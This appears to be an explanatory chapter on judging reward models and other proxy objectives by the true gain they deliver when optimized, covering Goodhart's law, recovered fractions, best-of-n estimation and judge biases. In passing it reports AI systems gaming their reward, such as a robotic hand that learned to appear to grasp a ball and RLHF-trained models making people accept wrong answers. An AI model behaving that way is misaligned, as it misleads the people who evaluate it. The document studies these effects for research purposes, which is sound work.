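# Judging a proxy objective by the improvement it delivers when it is optimized

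## Proxies, true objectives and optimization pressure

A *proxy objective* is a quantity that people measure and optimize in place of the *true objective*, which they care about more but cannot easily measure. Doctors lower blood pressure because they want to prevent strokes that may be years away. Developers train a language model to earn high marks from a scoring program because they want answers that people find good but cannot pay people to read them all. People usually judge a proxy by how well it agrees with labels, meaning known cases of better and worse. A more direct test is to optimize the proxy and measure how much the true objective improves.

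The two tests can disagree. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran both on nine *reward models*, which are models trained to score a language model's answers roughly as people would. On a set of 16,038 human votes between pairs of answers, excluding ties, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gave the higher score to the answer people preferred 62.37% of the time, and InternLM2-7B-Reward did so 62.05% of the time. The researchers then used each reward model to train a copy of the same language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same prompts and procedure. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote. The original model scored 1178, the copy trained with InternLM2 scored 1204, and the copy trained with Skywork scored 1176, so training with Skywork produced no improvement that voters could detect.

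A gap of 28 points is modest, equivalent to winning about 54% of head-to-head votes on the Elo-style scale that Chatbot Arena uses. But the 95% intervals do not overlap, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times larger than the original model, scored only 50 points above it. Training with InternLM2 gained half as much. In a second such pair, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B agreed with voters 59.28% and 59.12% of the time, and the copies trained with them scored 1172 and 1200, respectively.

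These pairs are the striking cases among nine reward models, tested with one base model and one training method. The two reward models that agreed with voters most often also produced the two best copies, and agreement predicted the final score better than the other measures of human preference that Frick and colleagues tried. The voters' labels were informative, but not enough to distinguish Skywork from InternLM2.

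### Why people optimize stand-ins, and why they test them on labels

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can rarely write down a reward that captures exactly what they want. People could judge the outputs instead, but optimization needs judgments faster than any group of people can supply them. One set of experiments in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) needed about 35 million scored answers. Frick and colleagues collected 12,190 human votes in six days, a pace at which 35 million would take about 47 years.

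A program can check the answers to some tasks, which removes the need for a reward model, but the check is still a proxy. Shang and colleagues note that unit tests for code are always incomplete, and that checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps. For open-ended tasks with no such check, developers can have another language model mark answers against a rubric or use a reward model trained on human preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a preference reward model as its main reward.

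Agreement with labels became the usual test of a reward model largely because it takes little work. It doesn't require an explicit statement of the true objective, and once annotators have compared some answers, anyone can test any number of reward models on the same comparisons. Testing by optimization means training and evaluating a new language model for every reward model, and Frick and colleagues stopped at nine because of the cost. Label agreement also avoids a problem that Wen and colleagues mention. When a trained model turns out badly, the final result alone does not show whether the reward model or the training is at fault.

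### The basic vocabulary

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a prompt. Researchers call a rule for producing outputs in this way a *policy*. The *starting policy* is the policy before any optimization against the proxy. In the Frick experiment, it was the original Llama model.

The raw material for most reward models is the *preference comparison*: a prompt, two answers, and a record of which one somebody preferred. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats the probability of preferring answer A to answer B as a function of the difference between their scores:

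$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. Training a reward model then amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction, so a raw score of 7 means nothing by itself. This is one reason people evaluate reward models on comparisons.

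*Ranking accuracy* is the share of labelled comparisons in which the proxy gives the preferred answer the higher score. For a set $S$ of comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

$$\text{Acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in S} \mathbf{1}\left[\,r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the proxy scores the preferred answer above every rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Guessing would get 50% on pairs. Votes are noisy, and even the best judge in the Frick comparison, an ensemble of large language models, reached only 68.59%, so 62% is better than it may look. The formula counts every mistake equally, whether the two answers were nearly equal or one of them was very bad.

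When numerical values of the true objective are available, people can also compute the *correlation* between proxy and true values. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for ranks. Both average over the whole sample, so a proxy can correlate strongly with the true objective and still be wrong about the few items at the very top, which are the ones optimization searches for.

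There are two common ways to optimize a language model against a reward. *Best-of-n* leaves the model alone: it draws n answers, scores them all and keeps the highest. *Reinforcement learning* changes the model itself. It generates answers, scores them, adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and repeats from the new position, often thousands of times. (Frick and colleagues used a relative, direct preference optimization or DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers that the reward model has picked out.)

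*Optimization pressure* is how hard someone pushes on the proxy. For best-of-n the natural gauge is n, and for reinforcement learning it is the length of training. A gauge that applies to both is the *KL divergence* from the starting policy $\pi_0$ to the optimized policy $\pi$:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

This measure of optimization pressure is the average logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become, taken over the answers that the optimized policy produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an unchanged policy has a value of zero. For best-of-n, the pressure is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. It grows slowly with $n$, so each further nat requires far more sampling than the last.

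Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) conclude in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that KL divergence works for comparing runs of one method but should not be used to compare different methods. They found that reinforcement learning increases KL much more than best-of-n does for a similar improvement. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing the proxy or true score.

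Medicine also uses proxies. A *surrogate endpoint* is a marker, such as a laboratory measurement or a scan, that stands in for a direct measure of benefit to patients in a clinical trial. This is close to the US legal definition, which appears in the *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the country's drug regulator. The FDA gives strokes as an example of an outcome that might take a very long time to study, and blood pressure as a marker that doctors understand the benefits of controlling. IFP, a think tank in Washington, adds that some outcomes are too rare to count in a trial, or ethically hard to observe. According to the FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*, 45% of the new drugs approved between 2010 and 2012 were approved on the basis of a surrogate endpoint. In this setting, the starting policy is existing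 care, and the optimization pressure is the intensity of treatment.

### Predicting with a proxy and aiming at it

A proxy can be used to make predictions, for example about which of two existing answers people liked better, and ranking accuracy measures how well it does this. It can also be used as a target, for example when a training process searches for whatever scores highest.

Answer length illustrates how predicting human votes can differ from serving as a good training objective. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which in effect picks the longer answer. It agreed with human voters 59.81% of the time, slightly more often than OffsetBias, a reward model that produced a 22-point gain over the original model when used for training. Length is a passable predictor because people tend to vote for longer answers, but when voters preferred the shorter answer,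 the baseline was right only 6.10% of the time. They did not train a model to maximize length, but doing so would presumably have made answers longer without making them better.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested the same creative-writing judges as evaluators, which judge a fixed set of outputs, and as rewarders, which supply the preferences used to train another model. They trained judges at five sizes and in two styles. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while "Answer-Only" judges gave the verdict straight away. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the Thinking judges were more accurate at every size. When the judges supplied preferences for training story-writing models, the Answer-Only judges produced the better peak result in seven of eight matched settings.

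"Better" there means better according to a larger model that served as the true objective. That model was also an Answer-Only judge from the same family, so it may have been biased toward the Answer-Only stories. In a small check, a different judge preferred those stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated Answer-Only stories shared the same opening line. The experiment is good evidence that the proxy that predicts better can be the worse one to train on, but weak evidence about which style of judge leads to stories that people would enjoy.

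A flip of this kind is possible because people collect the labels before training starts. Training then produces new answers that a fixed test set does not contain, and the proxy's errors on those answers are what matter from then on. Where the errors fall also matters, because a judge that is wrong about answers the policy hardly ever gives can have the same error rate as one that is wrong about the answers the policy is moving towards.

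### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any regularity seen in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither wording specifies how much optimization pressure causes the collapse, or how bad the collapse is. The proxy score may merely overstate a real gain, or the true objective may get worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) separates these outcomes in a simple model where the proxy equals the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the law holds only in a very weak form. If very large errors are common enough (the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), a higher proxy score goes with a lower true value among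 the top-scoring items.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An item that scores two points above average on the proxy will then have an expected true value one point above average, so selecting on the proxy still helps, but only half as much as the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

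*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values where the proxy's earlier relationship to the true objective no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in storms with winds above its design limit.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that breaks its link to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the class average without teaching students anything.

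*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with different aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Several of these four mechanisms can operate at once, and some are more worrying than others. Under well-behaved regressional noise alone, optimizing the proxy harder always improves the true objective at least a little more. Gao and colleagues saw the true score of their language models rise and then fall, so either another of the mechanisms or less well-behaved noise must have been involved.

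Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of all such effects depends on how strongly the proxy is optimized. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, treated each in turn as the true objective, and measured what share of the achievable true improvement came from optimizing each of the others. Ranking accuracy predicted that share with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, which they regard as the more aggressive optimizer. The two methods differ in more than strength, so the drop does not establish that stronger optimization weakens the correlation. But it raises the question, central to choosing a proxy, of whether agreement with labels is a good guide to what happens when the proxy is optimized, and at what pressure it stops being one.

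## The fraction of the possible improvement that a proxy recovers

In the Chatbot Arena experiment, training with InternLM2 raised the language model's score by 26 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the same training would have gained if the voters themselves had supplied the rewards. The *recovered fraction* is the ratio of those two gains:

$$F = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

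$J$ is the average value of the true objective. The starting policy is $\pi_0$, $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ is the result of optimizing the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the result of optimizing the true objective with the same method and the same pressure. At $F = 1$, optimizing the proxy works as well as optimizing the true objective. At $F = 0$ it produces no improvement, and below zero it makes the policy worse. Nobody knows $F$ for InternLM2, since live voters are too slow to train against. Researchers who calculate $F$ usually use a *gold reward model* in place of the true objective.

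Wen and colleagues use this formula but call it the "normalised drop ratio", which is confusing because a higher value is better. The sentence below their formula swaps the two policies, so the formula is the better guide.

Because $F$ subtracts the starting value and then divides, it stays the same if every true score is multiplied by 3 and increased by 10. This is useful because reward model scores have no natural zero or unit. $F$ still depends on whether the gains are averaged before or after dividing. In a small version of the test with five answers per prompt, Wen and colleagues calculate a ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. Suppose that on one prompt, optimizing the true objective would raise the true score by 10 and optimizing the proxy raises it by 5. On another, optimizing the true objective would raise the score by 0.1 and optimizing the proxy lowers it by 0.1.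 The average of the two ratios is −0.25, because the second prompt counts as much as the first even though its possible gain is much smaller. The ratio of the total gains is 0.49.

### One proxy at several pressures

A small example shows how much $F$ can change. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a system with only five possible outputs:

| Output | a | b | c | d | e |
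|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| True value | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Proxy score | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The proxy is nearly right about the three common outputs but badly wrong about the two rare ones. It would correctly rank 94% of pairs of different outputs drawn from the starting policy.

The starting policy has an average true value of 0.3085. The next table gives the average after best-of-n selection on the proxy, the average after best-of-n selection on the true values, and the resulting recovered fraction.

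| Candidates (n) | Selecting on the proxy | Selecting on the true value | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.477 | 0.487 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.680 | 0.798 | 0.76 |
| 14 | 0.644 | 0.865 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.354 | 0.900 | 0.08 |
| 128 | 0.261 | 0.900 | −0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.102 | 0.900 | −0.35 |

With 14 candidates, for instance, selecting by the proxy gains 0.336 of an achievable 0.557, a fraction of 0.60. With two candidates, d and e are seldom in the pool, so their inflated scores have little effect. With 14, the chance that the pool contains at least one of them is 44%, and the proxy scores either of them above c. With 128, the chance is over 99%, and the selected output is worse on average than one drawn at random from the starting policy.

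### What to divide by

Each fraction in the table is the proxy's improvement divided by the improvement the true objective would have achieved with the same number of candidates. Dividing instead by the best improvement possible with any amount of search, which here means always producing c, lowers the fraction at two candidates from 0.94 to 0.28. The proxy made almost no mistakes there, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from having drawn only two candidates. The second fraction therefore reflects both the quality of the proxy and the amount of search. By 14 candidates the two fractions are nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.57.

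*Policy regret*, which Wen and colleagues define before turning to their ratio, measures the distance from the top instead of the distance from the start:

$$\text{Regret} = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

$J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the true values of the best and worst policies that are no further from the starting policy, in KL divergence, than $\pi$ is. A regret of 0 is best and 1 is worst. Suppose the starting policy scores 50, the best policy within reach 60, the worst 0, and the proxy-optimized policy 56. The proxy-optimized policy has a regret of 4/60, or 0.07, and the starting policy has a regret of 10/60, or 0.17. Both look good because the worst policy scores so far below them. The recovered fractions are 0.6 for the proxy-optimized policy and 0 for the starting policy. Measuring from the starting policy is more useful for deciding whether a proxy is worth optimizing.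 Regret is also hard to calculate, since nobody can find the best and worst policies for a language model, and Wen and colleagues adopted the ratio as a computable substitute.

The denominator can also be a theoretical upper bound on the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true values of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that no policy within $K$ nats of the start can then raise the average by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is how far the whole distribution can shift within $K$ nats, because shifting it up by $\delta$ moves the policy $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats from the start. The improvement is therefore at most two standard deviations at two nats and four at eight nats.

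With this ceiling, researchers don't need a second optimization run. But real scores are not exactly normal, and practical methods fall a little short of the ceiling even with a perfect proxy. Best-of-16 on the true values gains 1.77 standard deviations, compared with a ceiling of 1.92, so a perfect proxy would score 0.92.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that when everything known about the true objective comes from $M$ preference comparisons, the gain cannot exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Dividing a proxy's gain by this bound would measure how well the proxy uses its comparisons, which is useful to know before paying for more of them.

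For choosing between two proxies at the same pressure, the denominator makes no difference, because both gains have the same one. *Selection regret* takes advantage of this. Shang and colleagues use it to grade a method of choosing among reward models, such as picking the one with the highest ranking accuracy:

$$\text{Selection regret} = 100 \times \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}}$$

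$R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest true gain that any of the available reward models produced, and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the gain from the one that the method picked. If those gains are 0.20 and 0.15, the selection regret is 25. Computing selection regret requires no optimization against the true objective, which is a large practical advantage. However, it does not measure whether any of the candidates was good. If optimizing the true objective would have gained 2.0, the best reward model recovered only a tenth of the possible improvement, but picking it would still give a selection regret of zero.

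The recovered fraction is easy to confuse with what Wen and colleagues call the degree of overoptimization, which is the true score of the optimized policy divided by its proxy score. That ratio measures how much of the rise in the proxy is real. In the earlier example of a proxy with as much noise as signal, it is one half, but the recovered fraction under best-of-n is 0.71. The two differ because noise spreads the proxy's scores 1.41 times as widely as the true values. The candidate with the highest proxy score is therefore 1.41 times as far above average on the proxy as the truly best candidate is on the true values, and half of that proxy gain is real, which gives 0.71 of the possible improvement.

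### Matching the pressure

"The same pressure" can mean several things. For best-of-n, the obvious choice is to use the same n for the proxy and the true values, which takes the same compute. When answers are long and almost never repeat, this also gives the same KL divergence from the starting policy, but in the five-output system it does not. With 1,000 candidates, selecting on the proxy nearly always returns e, which gives a divergence of 5.2 nats. The divergence is only 1.8 nats when selecting on the true values, which always returns c. The standard formula gives 5.9 nats for both, but it is only an upper bound.

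With reinforcement learning, equal optimization effort more often moves policies unequal distances from the starting policy. Wen and colleagues matched effort by training the policies in each comparison with identical settings. Two such runs can still end at different distances, since a reward that separates answers sharply can move a policy faster than one that scores them all about the same. Matching the distance, measured by KL, would instead compare the proxy with what the true objective could have achieved by moving the policy equally far. But Wen and colleagues found KL difficult to control, and, as Gao and colleagues warn, it does not put different methods on a common scale.

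KL also doesn't measure the direction in which a policy moves. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the proxy overrates. A policy can move 0.280 nats and cut the probability of the overrated output from 33% to 15%. Another can exploit the proxy's error, raising that probability to 40%, while moving only 0.013 nats.

Another option is to match the two optimizations by their gain in proxy score. Gao and colleagues tried measuring optimization this way and found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike than they did when measured by KL. The proxy score works poorly for computing a recovered fraction, though, because optimizing the true objective may not raise it very far. In the five-output system, selecting on the proxy raises the proxy score to 1.00, but selecting on the true values raises it only to 0.80, so proxy scores above 0.80 can't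 be matched.

The sensible choice is probably whatever will limit the optimization in practice. That is n for someone paying for samples, training steps for someone with a fixed training budget, and KL for someone who uses a penalty to keep the policy close to where it started.

### The peak, one pressure or the whole curve

A *recovery curve* plots the recovered fraction against optimization pressure. In the five-output system, it starts at 0.94 with two candidates, falls throughout, and crosses zero at 87. The true value rises until eight candidates. Between two and eight, optimizing the proxy therefore delivers growing improvements, but they are a shrinking fraction of what optimizing the true objective would deliver. So a falling recovery curve is not evidence of overoptimization, which requires the true value to fall.

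Researchers often report a single number instead. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues report the peak, which is the highest average true gain at any n up to 8,192. This suits their aim of finding out how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. But it overstates what someone about to use a proxy can expect, because finding the peak requires measuring the true objective, and there would be little need for a proxy if the true objective were easy to measure.

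Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) measured this advantage in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained strong language models on the imperfect labels of weaker ones and calculated the "performance gap recovered", a ratio of the same form as $F$. The ratio is 0 at the weak model's own performance and 1 at the performance of the strong model trained on correct labels. On language-processing tasks, stopping at the step with the best true accuracy gave a ratio 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping at the step that looked best on the weak labels. On a reward modelling task, the advantage over the final step was about 5 points. Burns and colleagues say that choosing the step by true accuracy "cheats". They add that their best accuracies may also be slightly too high because the maximum of several noisy measurements tends to include some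 luck.

The other simple choice is to fix the pressure in advance, as Wen and colleagues did by using 1,280 candidates for best-of-n. This is a fair test for anyone who will work at that pressure, but in the five-output system a proxy would pass the test with eight candidates and fail it with 128.

The choice between measuring the true value at its peak and at the end of optimization matters more if the value often falls after its peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens in small simulated environments, where the best and worst possible policies could be calculated and their true values set to 1 and 0. Optimization pressure ran from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning unrestrained optimization. The paper defines drop height as the true value at full pressure minus the highest true value reached. The true value dropped in 19.3%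 of the experiments, and in the rest it was the same at the peak and at the end. That rate depends on the environments and rewards sampled, so it can't be used to estimate how often language model training continues past the peak. Language model training also has no natural point of full pressure, which is a good reason to show the curve and mark where the intended use falls on it.

### Values above 1, below 0 and near an empty denominator

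With best-of-n, the true recovered fraction cannot exceed 1, because no choice from a given pool is better than the best candidate in it. A higher measured value must come from noise, such as a luckier pool for the proxy. With reinforcement learning, the fraction can exceed 1 because training on the true objective may not find the best policy available.

Shang and colleagues prove that some errors in a proxy are helpful because they keep training from stalling on mediocre outputs. Suppose the best output has a true value of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1, and the starting policy produces the mediocre output far more often than the best one. Training on the true values first concentrates the policy on the mediocre output and can stall there for a very long time. Training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 moves the policy directly to the best one. If the average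 true value was −0.5 at the start, then during the stall the proxy run has raised it by 1.5 and the true-value run by 1.3, so the recovered fraction is 1.15. Given enough time, the true-value run would catch up and the fraction would fall to 1.

A negative recovered fraction shows that optimizing the proxy lowered the true value, but its size is not a reliable measure of how much. Wahi gives the same five outputs a second proxy, which overrates the common, worthless output a. Using this proxy to select between two candidates lowers the true value from 0.3085 to 0.179, for a recovered fraction of −0.73. Selecting among 1,000 lowers the true value further, to zero, yet the recovered fraction rises to −0.52 because the possible improvement, which is the denominator, grew faster than the loss. Once a recovery curve is below zero, it is better to look at the true values.

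The ratio is also unreliable when there is little room to improve. If the starting policy scores 0.88 and optimizing the true objective brings it to 0.90, an error of 0.01 in measuring the proxy's result changes the recovered fraction by 0.5. If the run on the true objective ends slightly below the start, the denominator is negative, and a harmful proxy can appear to do well. For example, a loss of 0.04 from the proxy divided by a loss of 0.02 from the true objective gives a recovered fraction of 2. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the performance gap recovered as invalid whenever the weak model outperforms the supposed ceiling. It helps to add up the gains over many prompts before dividing, and to report both gains next to the ratio.

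### Whether the ratio grades the proxy or the optimizer

The recovered fraction is open to Wen and colleagues' objection that a bad result may come from the training rather than the proxy. Dividing by the gain from a run on the true objective partly answers this, because a weak optimizer shrinks both gains. But the fraction can still depend on the optimizer, since one optimizer may find mistakes in the proxy that another never reaches.

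A proxy's value as a target depends on the optimizer. Wahi also optimized the first proxy with a method that can shift probability in only one fixed direction, up to a limit, as a crude model of editing a prompt. The true value ended at 0.603. Optimizing the true values directly with the same method would have reached 0.607, so the proxy recovered about 98% of the possible improvement. Under best-of-1,000, the same proxy recovered −35%. Its scores, errors and 94% ranking accuracy were the same in both cases, so no single grade for the proxy could have predicted both results.

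I find the reply convincing as a defence of the definition.

A recovered fraction applies to a particular starting policy, training method and optimization pressure, and someone who changes any of them has to measure it again. A developer with a disappointing result also can't tell from the fraction alone whether to buy better labels or change the training. To find out, they can vary one at a time. If a new training method raises the recovered fraction while the proxy stays the same, the old method was at least part of the problem.

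## Measuring the true gain when the true objective is costly, noisy or simulated

Anyone who can measure the true objective with little time or money can optimize it directly and doesn't need a proxy. When measuring takes more, it can still be practical to grade a proxy by its true gain, because grading usually takes far fewer measurements than optimizing does. Wen and colleagues needed tens of millions of scored answers for one set of experiments, but about 1,200 head-to-head votes give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the copies that Frick and colleagues trained with InternLM2 and Skywork. Chatbot Arena visitors were casting that many votes in less than a day.

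The developer can then use the proxy millions of times. After a large change to the starting policy, training method or optimization pressure, the developer needs a new vote, but not a vote on every answer.

The denominator of the recovered fraction, which is the gain from optimizing the true objective directly, is harder to measure because people can't supply rewards fast enough for reinforcement learning. It is easier to measure with best-of-n. If people rate 16 answers to each of 100 prompts, those 1,600 ratings are enough to estimate both the numerator and the denominator for every n up to 16.

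### Where the true scores come from

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human labels, which were too expensive in the quantities they needed. The gold model gives unlimited scores with no random noise, and researchers can optimize against it directly to get the denominator. However, the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so any mistakes in them count as correct. Gao and colleagues point out that this setup leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models correlate with one another, so results may not carry over to human judgment.

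A stronger language model can act as the judge without special training, but it has its own biases. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) lists several documented ones: judges are swayed by the order of the answers and favour long answers, their own outputs and predictable text. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), judges grading code give too much credit for clean structure and descriptive comments and too little weight to defects that matter when the program runs. In one case the judge gave 4 out of 5 and the human reviewer gave 2.

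A judge's most damaging errors are those it shares with the proxy. In the earlier example, a proxy with as much noise as signal recovers 0.71 of the possible improvement under best-of-n. A judge with exactly the same errors would put the fraction at 1, because it would overrate every answer that the proxy overrated. If the judge's errors were equally large but independent of the proxy's, they would average out over many selected answers, and the judge would measure the proxy's gain correctly. A mediocre judge with independent errors can therefore be more useful than an accurate one that shares the proxy's errors.

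Language models that fail independently are hard to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. Replacing a judge with a stronger one may therefore increase the overlap in errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that using judges from different providers doesn't guarantee independent failures, and recommends measuring shared errors on answers that the optimized policy can produce.

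Human ratings can correct a judge's scores. The judge scores every answer, people score a random sample, and the average difference between the two on that sample becomes the correction. People have to rate outputs of the optimized policy, because a fixed judge's errors change as the model it judges changes. *Frozen Judges* cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that this method reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human scores. A correlation of 0.7 can at best halve the number of labels, and 0.9 can cut it to about a fifth.

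Human ratings share errors with a proxy trained on people's votes, because the proxy also learns their mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. *Frozen Judges* cites evidence that training a language model on human feedback can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Raters with more time or expertise than the original labellers are probably a better check than more raters of the same kind.

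Tasks with checkable answers don't need a judge. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, used 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They stored 512 answers to each problem from each of three language models, and selected among them with the reward model OASST-RM-2.1. As the number of candidates grew, the reward model's score for the selected answer rose, while the share of selected answers that were correct peaked and then fell. The correctness scores are trustworthy, but they cover one narrow kind of task, and a reward model that fails on school mathematics may still be good at choosing between essays.

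Long-run outcomes, such as whether customers keep their subscriptions or patients live longer, are often closest to what people care about. But they take a long time to observe, and chance variation can hide the effect of any single change. Technology companies therefore pool many past experiments, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

### The whole best-of-n curve from one pool of answers

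The direct way to measure best-of-100 is to draw 100 answers, let the proxy pick one, obtain its true score, and repeat many times. This is wasteful, and the whole process has to start again for every other n. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper about a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, gives a better method. Draw N answers to a prompt once, get a proxy score and a true score for each, and sort them by ascending proxy score. If $t_i$ is the true score of the answer in position $i$, the estimated true value of best-of-n is:

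$$\hat{J}(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, t_i$$

Each answer's weight is the fraction of possible sets of n answers in which it ranks highest. The pool contains $\binom{N}{n}$ such sets. Answer $i$ ranks highest in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of them, because the other $n-1$ members must all come from the $i-1$ answers below it. The formula therefore averages the result over every possible set without listing them. It is unbiased because each set is a fair draw of n answers. The same labels can be used for every n up to N.

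Suppose five answers, in ascending order of proxy score, have true scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.38. For n = 2 candidates, the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the weighted average is 0.41. For n = 3, the weights are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the weighted average is 0.36. For n = 5, only the last answer counts, so the result is 0.1. Sorting the answers by true score and applying the n = 2 weights gives 0.56, the value of selecting on the true objective. The recovered fraction for n = 2 is the proxy's gain over the average, 0.03, divided by the true objective's gain, 0.18, or 0.17.

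As n grows, the weight moves to the few answers with the highest proxy scores. The top answer always has a weight of n/N. The next table shows this for a pool of 1,000 answers. Its last column gives the number of labels whose plain average would be as noisy as the estimate, if all the labels are equally noisy.

| n | Weight on the top answer | Weight on the top ten | Equivalent number of labels |
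|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 190 |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | 19 |
| 500 | 50% | 99.9% | 3 |

At n = 500, a thousand labels give about as much information as three, and one mistaken rating of the top answer can completely change the result. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. The concentration of weight can also save labels. At n = 100, the 50 answers with the highest proxy scores carry 99.5% of the weight, so people could skip labeling the other 950 when estimating the proxy's gain. Those labels are still needed to estimate the denominator, because the proxy may have given the truly best answer a low score.

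Schweisthal and colleagues need only one true score per prompt. They weight each scored answer by how much more likely best-of-n is to return it than the starting policy is. This ratio is about $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that score lower on the proxy. At n = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of about 37, and a median answer has a weight near zero. Using a second model to predict the unmeasured true scores reduces the noise, but estimates at large n remain uncertain. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore suggest calculating a lower confidence bound on the improvement at each n and choosing the n with the highest bound, or using a single answer if no bound is above zero.

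*WebGPT* replaced human ratings with scores from a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data. These scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. According to the paper, they are likely to be too high at large enough n, because answers that exploit the first reward model will eventually exploit the second one too.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a developer tests ten reward models that all produce the same true gain, and measures each gain with a standard error of 0.05. The model with the highest measured gain will appear, on average, about 0.08 better than it is, because picking the highest measurement favors models whose gains were overestimated. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. It works the same way as regressional Goodhart, except that the noise is in the measurements of the true objective rather than in the proxy.

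*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two ways to define the size of the curse: as the gap between the winner's estimate and the true value of the best option, or as the gap between the winner's estimate and the winner's true value. A developer who wants to forecast the benefit of the reward model they picked needs the second.

The winner's curse also inflates the denominator of the recovered fraction. If answers are selected by a noisy human rating and the same ratings are then averaged to measure the gain, the estimate is too high because some answers were selected for ratings that were high by chance. Suppose noise and true quality contribute equally to the variance of the ratings. Best-of-16 on true quality would gain 1.77 standard deviations of true quality, but reusing the ratings would give an estimate of 2.50. A proxy that gained 1.0 would then appear to recover 40% of the possible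 improvement, when it had recovered 57%.

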